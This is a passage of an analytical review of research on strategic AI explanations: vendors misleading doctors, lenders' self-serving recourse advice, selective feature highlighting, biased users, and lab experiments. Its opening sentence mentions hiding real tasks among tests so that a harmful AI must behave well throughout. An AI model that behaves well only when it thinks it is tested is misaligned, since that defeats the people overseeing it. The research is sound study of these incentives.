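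In another proposed approach, the designer hides real tasks among tests. A harmful AI that can't tell them apart has to behave well throughout or risk exposure, so enough tests can substitute for a long public record.

### When a misleading explanation costs the vendor nothing

The first calculation required a future worth three cases, on the assumption that every lie comes out immediately. If a lie comes out only with probability r, the condition becomes

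r × (number of future cases) ≥ 3

where the number of cases allows for discounting. With a one-in-ten chance of discovery, the vendor needs to value 30 future cases. Delay matters as well. If the vendor can advise on nine more patients before the truth about the first one comes out, it can lie about all of them, and it needs to value about 25 future cases even if discovery is certain.

The chance of discovery may be low because of *selective labels*, meaning people learn the outcome only when they make a particular decision. A lender, for example, never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. A healthy patient who gets treatment and stays well may look like a successful cure, so the doctor might never learn that the "strong evidence" was false. But an ill patient who goes untreated is likely to come back, so reputation should restrain an insurer that wants less treatment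 more than a vendor that wants more.

Even a known outcome may not count against the explanation. A doctor who treats a healthy patient may blame her own judgement rather than the explanation, especially if she examined the patient herself. Outcomes are also better evidence about predictions than about reasons. For example, nothing that later happens to a refused loan applicant will show whether the bank gave the real reason.

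An individual user may have too few cases left to penalize the vendor. A doctor who expects to use the tool only twice more can't keep the vendor honest by herself, but if a hundred such doctors use it in turn and share their records, the vendor stands to lose about 200 cases. But each doctor might prefer to leave the checking to the others. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, argues that when people rely on AI without checking it, choices that suit each person can create a prisoner's dilemma that lowers standards for everyone.

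It also matters who keeps the shared record. Bird and Frug (2025), in *Keeping in the Dark with Hard Evidence*, study when an agent who controls what data a decision-maker sees can distort her long-run learning, even though every report consists of verifiable evidence. A vendor that collects its own customers' outcomes is in a position similar to the agent's.

Software updates make honesty harder to enforce, because a new version may follow a different explanation policy. If doctors judge each version afresh, the vendor risks losing their trust only for the cases that remain before the next update. If everyone knows the release date, the vendor has nothing to lose by misleading the doctor in the last case before it, so the doctor ignores the panel in that case. The vendor then has nothing to lose in the second-to-last case either, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first.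 Honesty can still be enforced if nobody can predict the date and the vendor always expects enough cases before the next update.

If doctors carry their trust over from one version to the next, the vendor has more to lose. But it can also earn their trust with an accurate version and exploit it with the next. Doctors would have to collect new outcomes to notice. If the update raised the false alarm rate from 1% to 1.5%, they would again need data on about 2,700 healthy patients.

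## Advice to people whom an algorithm has turned down

A doctor who uses a diagnostic tool every day can learn how far to trust it. Someone turned down for a bank loan usually can't, because they may apply only once or twice more. Another difference is that the doctor wants to know about a patient, whereas the applicant knows their own finances and wants to know about the lender's decision rule, such as whether paying off some debt would be enough to get the loan.

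*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes recourse, which aims at a better decision next time, from contesting a decision, which aims to change the one already made.

In *Bayesian Persuasion for Algorithmic Recourse*, Harris, Chen and colleagues treat recourse as a persuasion problem in which the state is the decision rule. Before training its model, the lender announces how it will turn the rule into recommendations. Neither side knows the rule yet, and both have the same prior over it. The lender then trains the model, learns the rule and recommends an action. The applicant works out what the recommendation implies about the rule and follows it if the expected benefit is worth the effort and expense.

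Lenders keep their scoring formulas secret partly because applicants might learn to manipulate them. Harris and colleagues also assume that the formula is fixed, since one department of a bank may set it while another advises applicants.

### Paying off debt that makes no difference

In their main example, the only feature is a credit score, and the applicant can either do nothing or pay off debt, which raises the score at a cost of c. Acceptance is worth 1 to the applicant and refusal −1, so turning a refusal into an acceptance is worth 2. There are three possibilities, depending on the lender's cut-off:

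- L: the applicant's score is too low, and the lender would refuse them even if they paid.
- M: the lender would accept them only if they paid.
- H: the lender would accept them anyway.

Suppose paying adds 40 points, and an applicant with a score of 600 expects a cut-off of around 670, with a standard deviation of 50. If that uncertainty is normally distributed, the probabilities are roughly 0.7 for L, 0.2 for M and 0.1 for H.

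The lender gains 1 if the applicant pays, whether or not it helps them. Its best policy is to recommend paying whenever the applicant is in M, and with probability q when they aren't. The applicant gains 2 − c by paying in M and loses c by paying elsewhere, so the obedience constraint is

π(M)(2 − c) ≥ q(1 − π(M))c

where π(M) is the prior probability of M. The highest q that satisfies it is

q = min{π(M)(2 − c) / (c(1 − π(M))), 1}

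With π(M) = 0.2 and c = 0.5, q is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. The probability that the lender recommends paying is therefore 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.8, although the probability that paying helps is only 0.2.

| What the lender reveals | Chance that the applicant pays | Applicant's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Its best recommendations | 0.8 | 0.2 × 1.5 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0 |
| The rule | 0.2 | 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3 |

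The difference can be much larger. If paying costs 0.2 and M has a probability of 0.09, the lender gets the applicant to pay 90% of the time, compared with 9% if it reveals the rule and 0% if it reveals nothing. A lender can most easily over-recommend steps that cost little and rarely help.

In this model the advice comes before the decision. Someone whom the lender has already refused is easier to persuade, because they know that they aren't in H, and this raises the probability of M from 0.2 to 0.2/0.9 = 0.22. The lender can then recommend paying 89% of the time, and the applicant's expected gain is still 0.

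### What "never worse off" means

Harris and colleagues conclude that the lender's best policy never leaves either side worse off in expectation than if the applicant got no advice. The applicant in the example is still 0.3 worse off than if they knew the rule.

The words "in expectation" also matter, because the average is over rules the lender might have ended up with. The doctor's good and bad recommendations averaged out over her patients, but once the lender has trained its model there is only one rule, and everyone with a score of 600 is in the same region. If the cut-off turns out to be 670, they are all in L. The lender tells three quarters of them to pay, and those applicants lose 0.5 each and get no loan, though they would have gained under a different cut-off.

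Harris and colleagues expect this kind of persuasion to usually benefit society, because lenders tend to encourage sensible behaviour such as paying off debt. They acknowledge that other decision-makers could use it to encourage harmful behaviour. If paying off debt has benefits apart from the loan, c should be lower to reflect them, but a lower c also lets the lender recommend repayment more often.

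The guarantee also depends on the lender keeping its promise. Announcing the policy before training prevents the lender from designing it around the finished rule, but the lender could still ignore the policy later. If applicants expected the lender to recommend payment every time, they would ignore the advice, just as the doctor ignores a vendor whose messages carry no information.

The promise can be fairly weak, though. In the model of partly binding promises that Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego tested, the lender's payoff would stay at 0.8 even if the promise held only a quarter of the time.

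### More features and more actions

A realistic rule has weights for many features, so there are infinitely many possible rules. Harris and colleagues make the problem finite by grouping the rules into *equivalence regions*. Two rules are in the same region if, for every pair of actions, the difference in the applicant's payoff is the same under both rules. In the debt example, L and H form a single region because paying changes nothing in either. An applicant whom the lender advises to do nothing therefore doesn't learn whether they are already good enough or have no hope.

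The lender can then find its best policy by linear programming, as the vendor could, with one variable for each combination of region and action.

If each action changes a single feature, and the applicant has four possible actions for each of ten features, there are 4¹⁰ − 1 regions, or more than a million. Harris and colleagues therefore adapt a sampling method from Dughmi and Xu. The lender draws random rules from the prior, hides the real rule among them and solves the smaller problem for that sample. With five actions, 1,390 rules are enough to come within 0.1 of the lender's best payoff with 95% probability, however many features there are. But the method relaxes the obedience constraints, so an applicant might gain up to 0.1 by ignoring the advice.

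The researchers also ran a simulation using data on 9,282 customers with home-equity credit lines. They used four of the 23 recorded features, such as the number of satisfactory payments and the ratio of balance to credit limit. Each customer could improve one of the four or do nothing. The researchers trained a model that predicted repayment with 71% accuracy, then tested the policies on the 1,320 test customers it had classified correctly. The best policy always did at least as well for the lender as revealing everything or nothing. Its average advantage grew as customers became less certain about the rule.

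The first of these results follows from the theory, since the lender could always give advice equivalent to either alternative. The simulation adds an estimate of how large the advantage is, but this depends on the costs and feature effects that the researchers made up for each action, and on their assumption that customers' beliefs were centred on the true rule. Semi-synthetic data of this kind can show how the lender's advantage varies with such assumptions, but not whether real customers would understand the policy, follow the advice or repay their loans.

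### Explanations that promise too much

A company could describe how its model behaves and let people decide what to change, instead of recommending an action. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (Vo, Chau and colleagues, 2026) shows how an accurate description can mislead people.

In their example, an insurer scores risk as x², so a customer with x = 5 has a score of 25. The insurer explains the score with the straight line that touches the curve at that point, and the customer concludes that each unit of x adds 10. Reducing x costs the customer 9 a unit for the first three units and more after that, so they reduce it by three, expecting to gain 30 − 27 = 3. But the curve flattens as x falls, and their score drops only from 25 to 4. The reduction cost them 27 and improved their score by 21, leaving them 6 worse off than if they had done nothing.

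Vo and colleagues derive a condition that an explanation has to meet if it is never to cause such harm, whatever a person's costs. Let g be the real model, f the approximation that the explanation gives, x₀ the person's current features and x the features after a change, with lower scores being better. Then

f(x₀) − f(x) ≤ g(x₀) − g(x)

for every change that would really lower the score. In other words, the explanation must not overstate the benefit of any useful change. In the example it promised 30 where the model gave 21. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because it doesn't cover changes that look useful and actually make the score worse. It also applies to people who reason by Bayes' rule, with f as their average belief about the model.

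Common methods such as LIME and SHAP don't meet this condition by design. A SHAP-style score may not even indicate which way to change a feature. Vo and colleagues give a model in which raising one feature always lowers the risk score. But for the same person, that feature's importance score is −3 if other people's values range from 2 to 5, and +12 if they range from 2 to 8.

One remedy is to recommend a specific change and state the score that would result. The person can then compare the real benefit with the effort or expense to them, and either make the change or stay as they are. If they consider only those two options, the explanation can't harm them.

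The lender in Harris and colleagues' model recommends an action without stating the resulting decision. If it had to state the decision both with and without payment, applicants in L and H would see that paying wouldn't change it. Only those in M would pay, and the applicant's expected gain would rise from 0 to 0.3, as under full disclosure. So in the debt example, the lender's extra influence comes entirely from withholding those decisions.

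Vo and colleagues also prove that recommendations with stated outcomes can produce any set of harmless responses that other explanations can. If a company sees only people's recorded features, this result also requires *conditional homogeneity*, which means that people with the same features who get the same explanation respond in the same way. Without this condition, three drivers with identical records but different costs might respond to a description of the model in three ways, while a single recommendation allows only two. An insurer could reduce this problem by asking drivers beforehand whether they would rather take a driving course or install a tracking device.

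In a simulation with 100 people, LIME led 95% of them to make themselves worse off, and a curved approximation of the model did so for 49%. Recommendations that stated their outcomes harmed nobody, even when the researchers generated them at random, but this follows from how the simulated people choose. The other two results depend on a model with sharp curves, so they show that explanations can cause this harm but don't measure how common it is.

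A second experiment used German credit data to test whether the company benefits from designing its model and its recommendations together. Joint design raised the F₁ score, a measure of predictive accuracy, to 0.90, compared with 0.84 to 0.86 when the recommendations followed a standard formula. But 84% of the simulated applicants followed the jointly designed recommendations, compared with 100% for the standard ones.

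### Advice that asks for more than the applicant needs to do

A lender that is truthful about the outcome of a change can still choose which change to recommend. *Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior* (Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2020) studies a lender that recommends the change most profitable to itself among those the applicant would be willing to make.

Suppose a loan is worth 1 to an applicant. One change would cost them 0.3 and make them 80% likely to repay, and another would cost 0.9 and make them 90% likely to repay. Either would get them the loan. The lender mentions only the second, so the applicant gains 0.1 instead of 0.7. This advice passes Vo and colleagues' no-harm test because the applicant is still slightly better off than before. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez defend such advice, arguing that a bigger improvement in someone's finances probably benefits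 them in the long run. That may be true, but the applicant might have preferred to decide for themselves.

The lender can gain more by also adjusting its decision rule. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez show that its best rule may refuse already profitable customers if it can persuade them to become safer ones. These people would get a correct explanation of what to change, but grounds to contest the refusal might be more useful to them.

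Finding the lender's best set of explanations is NP-hard if it can use only a limited number. A simple method that adds the most valuable explanation at each step achieves at least 63% of the best possible payoff. On data from LendingClub, an online lender, and from a bank's credit-card customers, the algorithms gave the lender a higher payoff than explanations chosen to minimise applicants' effort. With 32 explanations for the credit-card customers, the algorithm chose explanations mainly for people aged 25 to 59 and none for those over 60. Reserving some explanations for each age group spread the improvements more evenly.

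Offering several options gives applicants more choice and the lender more information. In *Off-Policy Evaluation with Strategic Agents via Local Disclosure* (Vo, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), each refused applicant gets at least two recommendations. The lender sees people's features before and after they respond, so it can estimate how sensitive different kinds of applicant are to costs. These estimates are meant to predict how a new lending policy would perform, but a lender could also use them to work out the most demanding advice that each kind of applicant would follow.

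### Applicants who compare notes

Harris and colleagues assume that recommendations are private, and acknowledge that people who saw many of them might be able to reconstruct the rule. This would be easy in the debt example. The lender tells everyone with a score of 600 to pay in M, but tells a quarter of them to do nothing in L and H. If it decides at random for each applicant, ten people in L who compared their advice would have a 94% chance of finding that it differed. If it did, they would know that paying was useless.

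The lender could prevent this by making one random choice for everyone with the same score. Applicants could still learn from people with different scores, or from someone they knew who had paid and applied again.

Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez tested a milder kind of sharing, in which applicants sometimes saw a second explanation, picked at random from the lender's set, and followed whichever suited them better. The lender kept most of its advantage even when this happened often, perhaps because a random second explanation is seldom easier to follow than the first.

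Another approach is to tell every applicant the same thing. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024), the lender publishes a true but incomplete statement about its rule, such as a list of factors it doesn't use. The lender wants to accept qualified applicants and refuse unqualified ones, but both can spend effort or money to look better.

In one example, applicants' quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and only those at 1.9 or above are qualified. Raising one's apparent quality by some amount costs that same amount, and acceptance is worth 1. If the lender reveals that its cut-off is 2, everyone at 1 or above moves to 2, and only 55% of its decisions are right. Suppose instead that applicants think the cut-off is 1.8 with probability 0.9 and 2 with probability 0.1, and the lender, whose cut-off is still 2, confirms only that it is one of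 the two. Aiming for 2 rather than 1.8 raises an applicant's chance of acceptance by 0.1, which is worth the effort only for those already at 1.9 or above. All of them reach 2 and nobody else does, so every decision is right.

Cohen and colleagues measure success by the lender's accuracy, but the result is less attractive for applicants. The 45% who start between 0.9 and 1.8 all raise their apparent quality to 1.8. They spend an average of 0.45 each to do this, and the lender still refuses them all.

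### Groups that start with different information

The guarantee that advice does no harm on average requires applicants to have the right prior. Suppose that paying off debt really helps with probability 0.2, but that groups of applicants hold different beliefs about this. If the lender knows what each group believes and tailors its policy accordingly, the results are:

| Group's prior for M | Lender recommends paying | Real average gain |
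|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 47% of the time | 0.17 |
| 0.20 | 80% of the time | 0 |
| 0.24 | 96% of the time | −0.08 |

The slightly optimistic group would have done nothing without advice, so the advice makes it worse off. The pessimistic group does best because the lender has to be more truthful to persuade it. If the lender used the middle group's policy for everyone, the pessimistic group would ignore the advice, even when paying would have got them the loan.

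Real groups could differ in this way because people learn about lenders from their friends. In *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* (Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues, 2021), applicants infer the rule from the experiences of people they know. The rule that maximises total welfare can then lower some groups' true quality, although in many natural cases the lender can achieve the best possible improvement in every group at once.

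Applicants may also differ in how easily they can change. *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning* (Avasarala, Wang and Ziani, 2025) compares two groups that differ in this way when both see a noisy version of the scoring rule. If applicants take it at face value, the group that can change more easily can lose more, because it puts more effort into the wrong changes. If they allow for the noise, the gap between the groups stays limited and is often smallest when the lender reveals an intermediate amount of information. Partial disclosure isn't necessarily fairer, though, since the gap can also narrow because the better-off group does worse.

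### A better score without better prospects

Some changes raise a person's score without making them more likely to repay. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of opening dummy credit-card accounts. A lender that wants its loans repaid has a reason not to recommend this, but a company that earned a fee for each approved application would not have that reason.

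Such advice may also stop working. If enough people follow it, the score predicts repayment less well, and the lender retrains its model. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) proposes that the updated model should still accept anyone whom the old model would have accepted after following the advice, however much new data the lender has collected. In the debt example, suppose there is a 50% chance that retraining cancels the benefit of paying. Applicants who allow for this will pay only if M is at least 50% likely, so the lender can recommend payment at most 40% of the time. An unreliable rule therefore makes honest advice less valuable, but it also makes it harder for the lender to exaggerate.

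Avasarala and colleagues model how each recommended change affects a person's other features and their real chance of repaying. They look for a decision rule that retraining would leave unchanged. They tested the method on a simulated loan dataset and on records of 30,000 credit-card clients in Taiwan. Rules that took people's responses into account performed better than ordinary ones, and the difference grew as the responses became stronger. On the simulated data, complete retraining after each round never reached a stable rule when responses were strong, while small adjustments kept moving towards one.

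The method requires a correct map of what causes what. The researchers estimated the strength of each causal link from the data, and nobody in either dataset had received the advice. If the map is wrong, the lender could still recommend changes that improve only the score.

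## Users who do not reason as the theory assumes

Suppose a job applicant has two features, experience and references, each independently good with probability 1/2. A screening tool shows a hiring manager one of them. It shows a good one if there is one, and picks at random if both are good.

When the tool shows good references, a *naive* manager ignores why it chose to show them. She still thinks the applicant's experience has a 1/2 chance of being good, because the two features are independent. A *sophisticated* manager takes the tool's choice into account. Of the four equally likely kinds of applicant, three have at least one good feature and only one of those three has two, so she puts the probability at 1/3.

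The naive manager has learned only a true fact, but her mistake removes the main limit on persuasion, that a user's posteriors must average to her prior. She gives three quarters of applicants a 1/2 chance of being good on both counts and the rest no chance, so her posteriors average 3/8, although the true share is 1/4. If she interviews anyone with at least a 40% chance of being good on both, she will interview three quarters of the applicants. A sophisticated manager with the same rule would interview none.

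The error can grow when the tool has more to choose from. With ten such features, a tool that shows five good ones whenever it can leaves a naive manager expecting 7.5 good features in all. The true average for applicants with at least five good features is 6.0. Naive users also prevent unravelling because they infer nothing from a missing fact, so a provider that can't falsify anything can still leave out the bad news.

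### Choosing which facts to highlight

*Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making*, by Yifan Guo and Jann Spiess, compares these two kinds of user. A *highlighting policy* is a rule that picks a limited number of features for each case and shows their true values. Guo and Spiess assume that the designer and the user want the same thing, so the only problem is that the user can't take in everything.

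The best policy depends on how the user reasons. Suppose a case has a minor feature worth 0 or 1 and a major one worth 0 or 9, with all combinations equally likely. The tool can show only one feature, and the user has to estimate both. One policy shows the minor feature when the two add up to an odd number and the major feature otherwise. A sophisticated user can then always work out both values. For example, if she sees a minor feature of 0, she knows that the total is odd, so the major feature must be 9.

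A naive user does not notice the code. Half of the time she sees only the minor feature and guesses 4.5 for the major one, so her average squared error is 10.25. If the tool always showed the major feature, her error would be 0.25. Guo and Spiess call the difference between these two errors, 10 in this example, the *price of complexity*. The *price of simplicity* is what sophisticated users lose under a policy designed for naive ones. It is 0.25 here, but it would be 20.25 if both features were worth 0 or 9. Both prices can be arbitrarily large.

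Finding the best policy for sophisticated users is NP-hard, even if every feature is binary and the tool shows only one. Changing which feature the tool shows in one case changes what that feature implies in every other case. For naive users, the designer can treat each case separately and try every small set of features. With 43 features, there are 13,288 possible sets per case if the tool shows up to three, but almost two billion if it shows exactly ten, so Guo and Spiess also test a faster method that adds the most useful feature at each step.

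One test of these methods used survey data for 1,521 homes around Minneapolis and St. Paul. A simulated naive user had to estimate a home's value and its other features. The value, which the tool could not show, counted for half of the error score. A score of 1 meant the user did no better than with no information.

| What the tool shows | Error |
|---|---|
| The same ten features for every home | 0.385 |
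| Ten features chosen for each home | 0.160 |
| All 43 features | 0.236 |
| As many as help, chosen for each home (median 25) | 0.132 |

Ten well-chosen features therefore give the user a better estimate of a home's value than all 43 do. Guo and Spiess explain that weakly related features can make the estimate worse. All 43 features together also explain only about half of the variation in value. The algorithm does better because it has access to each home's actual value and picks features that move the user's estimate towards it.

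A seller's tool could use the same method to aim for a figure, say, 10% above the true value, by looking for true facts that lead a naive buyer towards it. Guo and Spiess acknowledge that a designer with other interests could deceive people by failing to highlight what matters most. The housing result is good evidence that selecting facts can greatly change a naive user's estimate, but much weaker evidence that the change will benefit her.

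Sophistication doesn't always reduce users' error either. On simulated homes that matched the statistical model, accounting for the selection cut the error from 0.275 to 0.107 when the tool showed three features. On the real homes, it raised the error slightly, from 0.249 to 0.264, which Guo and Spiess attribute to differences between the real homes and the model.

### Systematic errors in updating

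Other users know the policy but misapply Bayes' rule. In *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, De Clippel and Zhang (2020) show that the string-over-a-graph method still finds the provider's best policy if the user's posterior is a fixed distortion of the correct one, as it is under several well-known errors.

A *conservative* user moves only part of the way from her prior to the correct posterior. Suppose the doctor in the running example, with her prior of 1/3 and threshold of 1/2, moves halfway. She then treats only if the correct posterior is at least 2/3, because (1/3 + 2/3)/2 = 1/2. The vendor has to cut the share of healthy patients who get the "strong evidence" panel from a half to a quarter.

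*Base-rate neglect* means giving the prior too little weight. If the doctor takes the square root of the prior odds, she treats odds of 1 to 2 as 1 to 1.41, so weaker evidence is enough to persuade her.

*Correlation neglect* means counting the same evidence more than once. A highlighted region, an importance score and a sentence of written reasons may all come from one finding. A doctor who treats them as independent multiplies the odds by the same likelihood ratio three times. The fixed-distortion method doesn't cover this error in general, but the calculation is easy when the displays are exact copies.

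The vendor's best policy for each doctor gives these results:

| Doctor | Healthy patients who get the panel | Patients treated | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons correctly | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Moves half as far as she should | 25% | 50% | 83% |
| Moves a quarter as far as she should | 0% | 33% | 100% |
| Underweights the base rate | 71% | 80% | 53% |
| Counts one finding three times | 79% | 86% | 47% |

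Without the tool, she would be right about 67% of patients. So the last two doctors would do better to switch it off, which is never true of a doctor who reasons correctly. The conservative doctors gain from their error because the vendor has to give them better evidence. De Clippel and Zhang similarly find that a shopper biased against a product can make better purchases on average than a rational shopper. The benefit has a limit, because a doctor who moves less than a quarter of the way will not treat even on conclusive evidence.

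De Clippel and Zhang also prove that no two distortions of this kind can be ranked for every provider. In one example, an employee wants his manager to launch a project and put him in charge, but she will pick a bolder colleague if she becomes too confident. Her conservatism lets the employee give her more accurate good news without losing the project to the colleague, which raises his expected payoff from 0.25 to 0.30.

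Conservatism also protects less well against a series of messages. With a rational user, a provider can achieve nothing with several messages that it couldn't achieve with one. But Azrieli and Das (2025) show in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* that repeated messages can overcome a conservative user's resistance. Suppose that a user thinks good and bad news equally likely and moves her estimate only halfway to what each message warrants. The tool tells her the truth once if the news is bad and twice if it is good. Her estimated probability of good news falls to 0.25 or rises to 0.875, which averages 0.56 instead of 0.5, although every message was true.

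In their courtroom example, the judge starts at a 25% probability of guilt and also moves halfway. One message can get at most a third of defendants convicted. But after evidence that proves innocence, she still thinks guilt 12.5% likely, so the prosecutor can keep ordering slightly unreliable tests until enough false positives accumulate. Azrieli and Das show that this always raises his conviction rate and that the rate can't exceed 62.5%, but they don't show that he can reach that limit. With a rational judge, he would get 50%.

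### Random mistakes

Some mistakes have no particular direction. Feng, Ho and Tang (2022), in *Rationality-Robust Information Design*, give a formula for the kind of inconsistent user described earlier. She acts with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−βd))

where d is how much better off she expects to be if she acts, and β measures how consistent she is. At β = 0 she tosses a coin, and as β grows she approaches perfect rationality.

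This changes how the provider should handle patients for whom treatment is the worse option. Suppose β = 10 and there are two equally common kinds of patient, for whom treatment is worse than no treatment by 0.2 and by 0.8. If the doctor can tell them apart, she mistakenly treats 11.9% of the first kind and 0.03% of the second, or 6% on average. If the tool pools them under "don't treat", the average disadvantage is 0.5 and she treats 0.7%. A censorship policy therefore suits a vendor that wants more treatments, because it leaves the weak cases ungrouped.

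Bare recommendations are as good as any set of explanations when the user is rational, but with an inconsistent user they can reduce the provider's payoff by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of states. Feng and colleagues also find that under the best policy, the provider tells more rational users less, as long as its payoff doesn't depend on the state. When it does, no single policy guarantees the provider any fixed share of its best payoff at every level of user consistency.

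Small mistakes by users have only a modest effect on how well the vendor can persuade them. Chen and Lin (2023), in *Persuading a Behavioral Agent*, let the user pick any action whose expected payoff is within some margin of the best. With a margin of 0.1 and one point for each right decision, the most reluctant doctor would treat only at a posterior of at least 0.55, and the most willing would treat from 0.45. The vendor could get 61% of patients treated in the worst case and 74% in the best, compared with 67% for a perfect reasoner. Chen and Lin prove that the worst and best cases both approach the perfect reasoner's result as the margin shrinks to zero, if each action is the single best choice in some state.

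That reassurance doesn't apply to users who learn by trial and error. Chen and Lin construct an example in which a provider does much better against a learning algorithm than it could against a rational user.

### Users who stop reading or checking

Attention takes effort, so even a careful user may not read everything. *Persuasion with Rational Inattention* (Bloedel and Segal, 2019) models a user who decides how much of the provider's information to take in. *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience* (Bloedel) explains the results using an online retailer. A retailer that wants customers to choose well gives a plain recommendation when the right choice is clear-cut and full details when it isn't, so customers know that details are worth reading. A retailer that wants revenue gives customers detailed information that distracts them and makes mistakes more likely, so a long explanation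 is poor evidence of good faith.

Advice can also replace checks that the user would otherwise have made. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, give an example with three kinds of patient:

| Condition | Share of patients | Value of treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 10% | 3 |
| Mild | 30% | 1 |
| Treatment is harmful | 60% | −3 |

Without AI, the doctor orders some tests and achieves an average value of 0.364 per patient, before the cost of testing. If an AI flags every severe case and no others, treating the unflagged patients would lose 5/3 on average, and she is no longer uncertain enough about them to justify a test. She treats only the flagged patients and achieves 0.300, or 17.6% less.

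This doctor makes no mistake by her own standards, since she saves 0.244 in testing costs, but the patients with the mild condition bear the loss. Chen and colleagues prove that such a loss can't occur when there are only two states, such as ill and healthy, so the running example can't show it. They also show that making advice easier to interpret can lower the quality of decisions. In their model nobody chooses the advice strategically, but an insurer that wanted fewer treatments would have reason to choose this flag.

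A user's ability to check can also lead a provider to disclose more. *Bayesian Persuasion with Costly Information Acquisition* (Matysková, 2018) finds that a sender's best policy leaves the receiver with no reason to gather information of her own. If the user can check easily, the provider has to tell her enough that checking isn't worth the effort. A user who never checks may therefore be naive, or she may be getting good information because the provider knows she could check.

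### Explanations that interpret what the user already knows

A provider can persuade a user without disclosing any new facts, by telling her what the facts mean. Joshua Schwartzstein and Adi Sunderam model this in *Using Models to Persuade* (2021). The user has some data and her own account of it. The persuader offers another account, and she adopts it if it makes the data more probable than her own account does. A written AI explanation often works like this, because it interprets facts from the file.

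Suppose a blood test is useless, with half of all patients getting a raised result whether or not they are ill. The doctor suspects as much, so her own account gives any result a probability of 1/2. After a raised result, the tool writes that everyone with the illness has a raised value, compared with 40% of healthy people. That account gives the result a probability of

1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0.4 = 0.6

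The tool's explanation fits the result better than the clinician's own, so she adopts it. Her posterior probability of illness becomes (1/3)/0.6 = 0.56, and she treats. After a normal result, the tool writes that the illness always keeps the value normal, and the same arithmetic leads her to treat again. She therefore treats everyone and is right about one patient in three, half as often as she would be without the tool.

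Her own account of the data limits how far the tool can raise her posterior. If her account gave the data a probability of f, no account that fits at least as well can take her posterior above (1/3)/f, so the tool can reach her threshold only if f is 2/3 or less. But detailed records make f tiny. If her account treats ten yes-or-no results as fair coin tosses, it gives any particular sequence a probability of 1/1,024. The limit is then above 1, so it no longer constrains her posterior.

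The trick works only if the interpretation comes after the result. In *The perils of a coherent narrative* (Ispano, 2022), the persuader interprets the news before it arrives, and the decision-maker adopts the interpretation only if it predicts the right frequency for each possible result. Her posteriors must then average to her prior again, so the tool could make only one of the two blood results a reason to treat. A simple way to apply this test is to ask what the tool would have written about the opposite result. The test may be too strict, though, because Ispano finds that interpretations tailored to the news sometimes benefit both sides.

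A provider may also control whether users understand its messages. Eliaz, Spiegler and Thysen study a sender who influences how the receiver interprets messages in *Strategic Interpretations*. De Clippel and Zhang note that this influence sometimes lets the sender get exactly the outcome it wants.

### Framing before the evidence arrives

The wording around an explanation can change what the user believes before she considers the evidence. In *Information Design with Large Language Models*, Dütting, Hossain and colleagues (2025) define a *framing* as a message that doesn't depend on the state and sets the user's prior, through any psychological mechanism. For example, a tool might introduce every report with a sentence about how often doctors miss the illness. In their model, the user then updates correctly on the evidence.

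If that sentence raised the doctor's prior from 1/3 to 0.4, the vendor could show the panel for two thirds of healthy patients instead of half. She would then treat 78% of her patients and make the right decision for 56% of all her patients. If it raised her prior to 1/2, she would treat every patient without any evidence from the vendor.

Dütting and colleagues find that framing is hard to optimise by itself. With a fixed explanation policy, a tiny change in the prior can switch the user's action, and even finding an approximately best prior is NP-hard. If the provider can adjust the evidence along with the wording, its best payoff changes smoothly and becomes easier to approximate. A rule that fixed what evidence a tool discloses but left its wording free would therefore make the wording harder for the provider to optimise, though it wouldn't remove the incentive to try.

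### Policies that suit different users

A vendor that always wants treatment benefits from errors that let the doctor's beliefs exceed, on average, what the evidence supports. Naivety about selection, base-rate neglect, double counting and a tendency to accept after-the-fact interpretations all do this. Conservatism hinders the vendor if it can send only one message, but may not if it can send many. Random mistakes can help or hurt the vendor, but small ones have little effect.

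A designer who shares the user's interests but doesn't know how she reasons can choose a policy that suits naive users. Sophisticated users who understand the policy and the data will usually do at least as well under it. The designer can also show the same features in every case. The choice of features then carries no information about the case, so naive and sophisticated users draw the same conclusions. In the opening example, if the tool always showed references, both managers would correctly assign a probability of 1/2 to experience.

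A fixed list also prevents a self-interested provider from choosing convenient facts case by case, as long as someone else draws up the list. But it gives users less useful information. In the housing exercise, the best fixed list of ten features that Guo and Spiess found left more than twice as much error as ten features chosen for each home.

Full disclosure suits fewer users than it seems to. If the tool can prove who is ill, every doctor in the table makes the right decisions, and Azrieli and Das show that a well-meaning provider can persuade even a very conservative user by repeating the proof. Uncertain findings are harder to communicate. Suppose a finding puts a patient's probability of illness at 45%, and the tool presents it as a highlighted region, a score and a written reason. A doctor who counts the finding three times will arrive at 69% and treat. To prevent this, the tool would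 have to make clear that all three displays come from the same finding.

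## Laboratory tests of persuasion with people

Economists have tested many of these predictions by paying students to play the game. One student plays the sender, who represents the provider, and another plays the receiver, who represents the user. The experiments use coloured balls, cards or numbers rather than AI, so the experimenter knows exactly what each player knew and could gain.

### One red ball and two blue ones

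Fréchette and colleagues tested their model of partly binding promises on 384 undergraduates at New York University. In each round, a computer drew a ball from an urn holding one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earned $2 for guessing the ball's colour correctly, and the sender earned $2 whenever the receiver guessed red. If red stands for ill, this is the vendor's problem, with the same prior (1/3) and threshold (1/2).

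The sender announces a policy by using sliders to set how often each colour of ball leads to the message "red", the message "blue" or no message. After learning the ball's colour, the sender can secretly revise the policy for that colour. As in the model, ρ is the chance that the announced policy applies rather than the revised one. In the verifiable versions, the software blocks messages that name the wrong colour.

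Two rules and three values of ρ (0.2, 0.8 and 1) make six versions of the game. Each student played one version for 25 rounds, always in the same role but with randomly changing partners.

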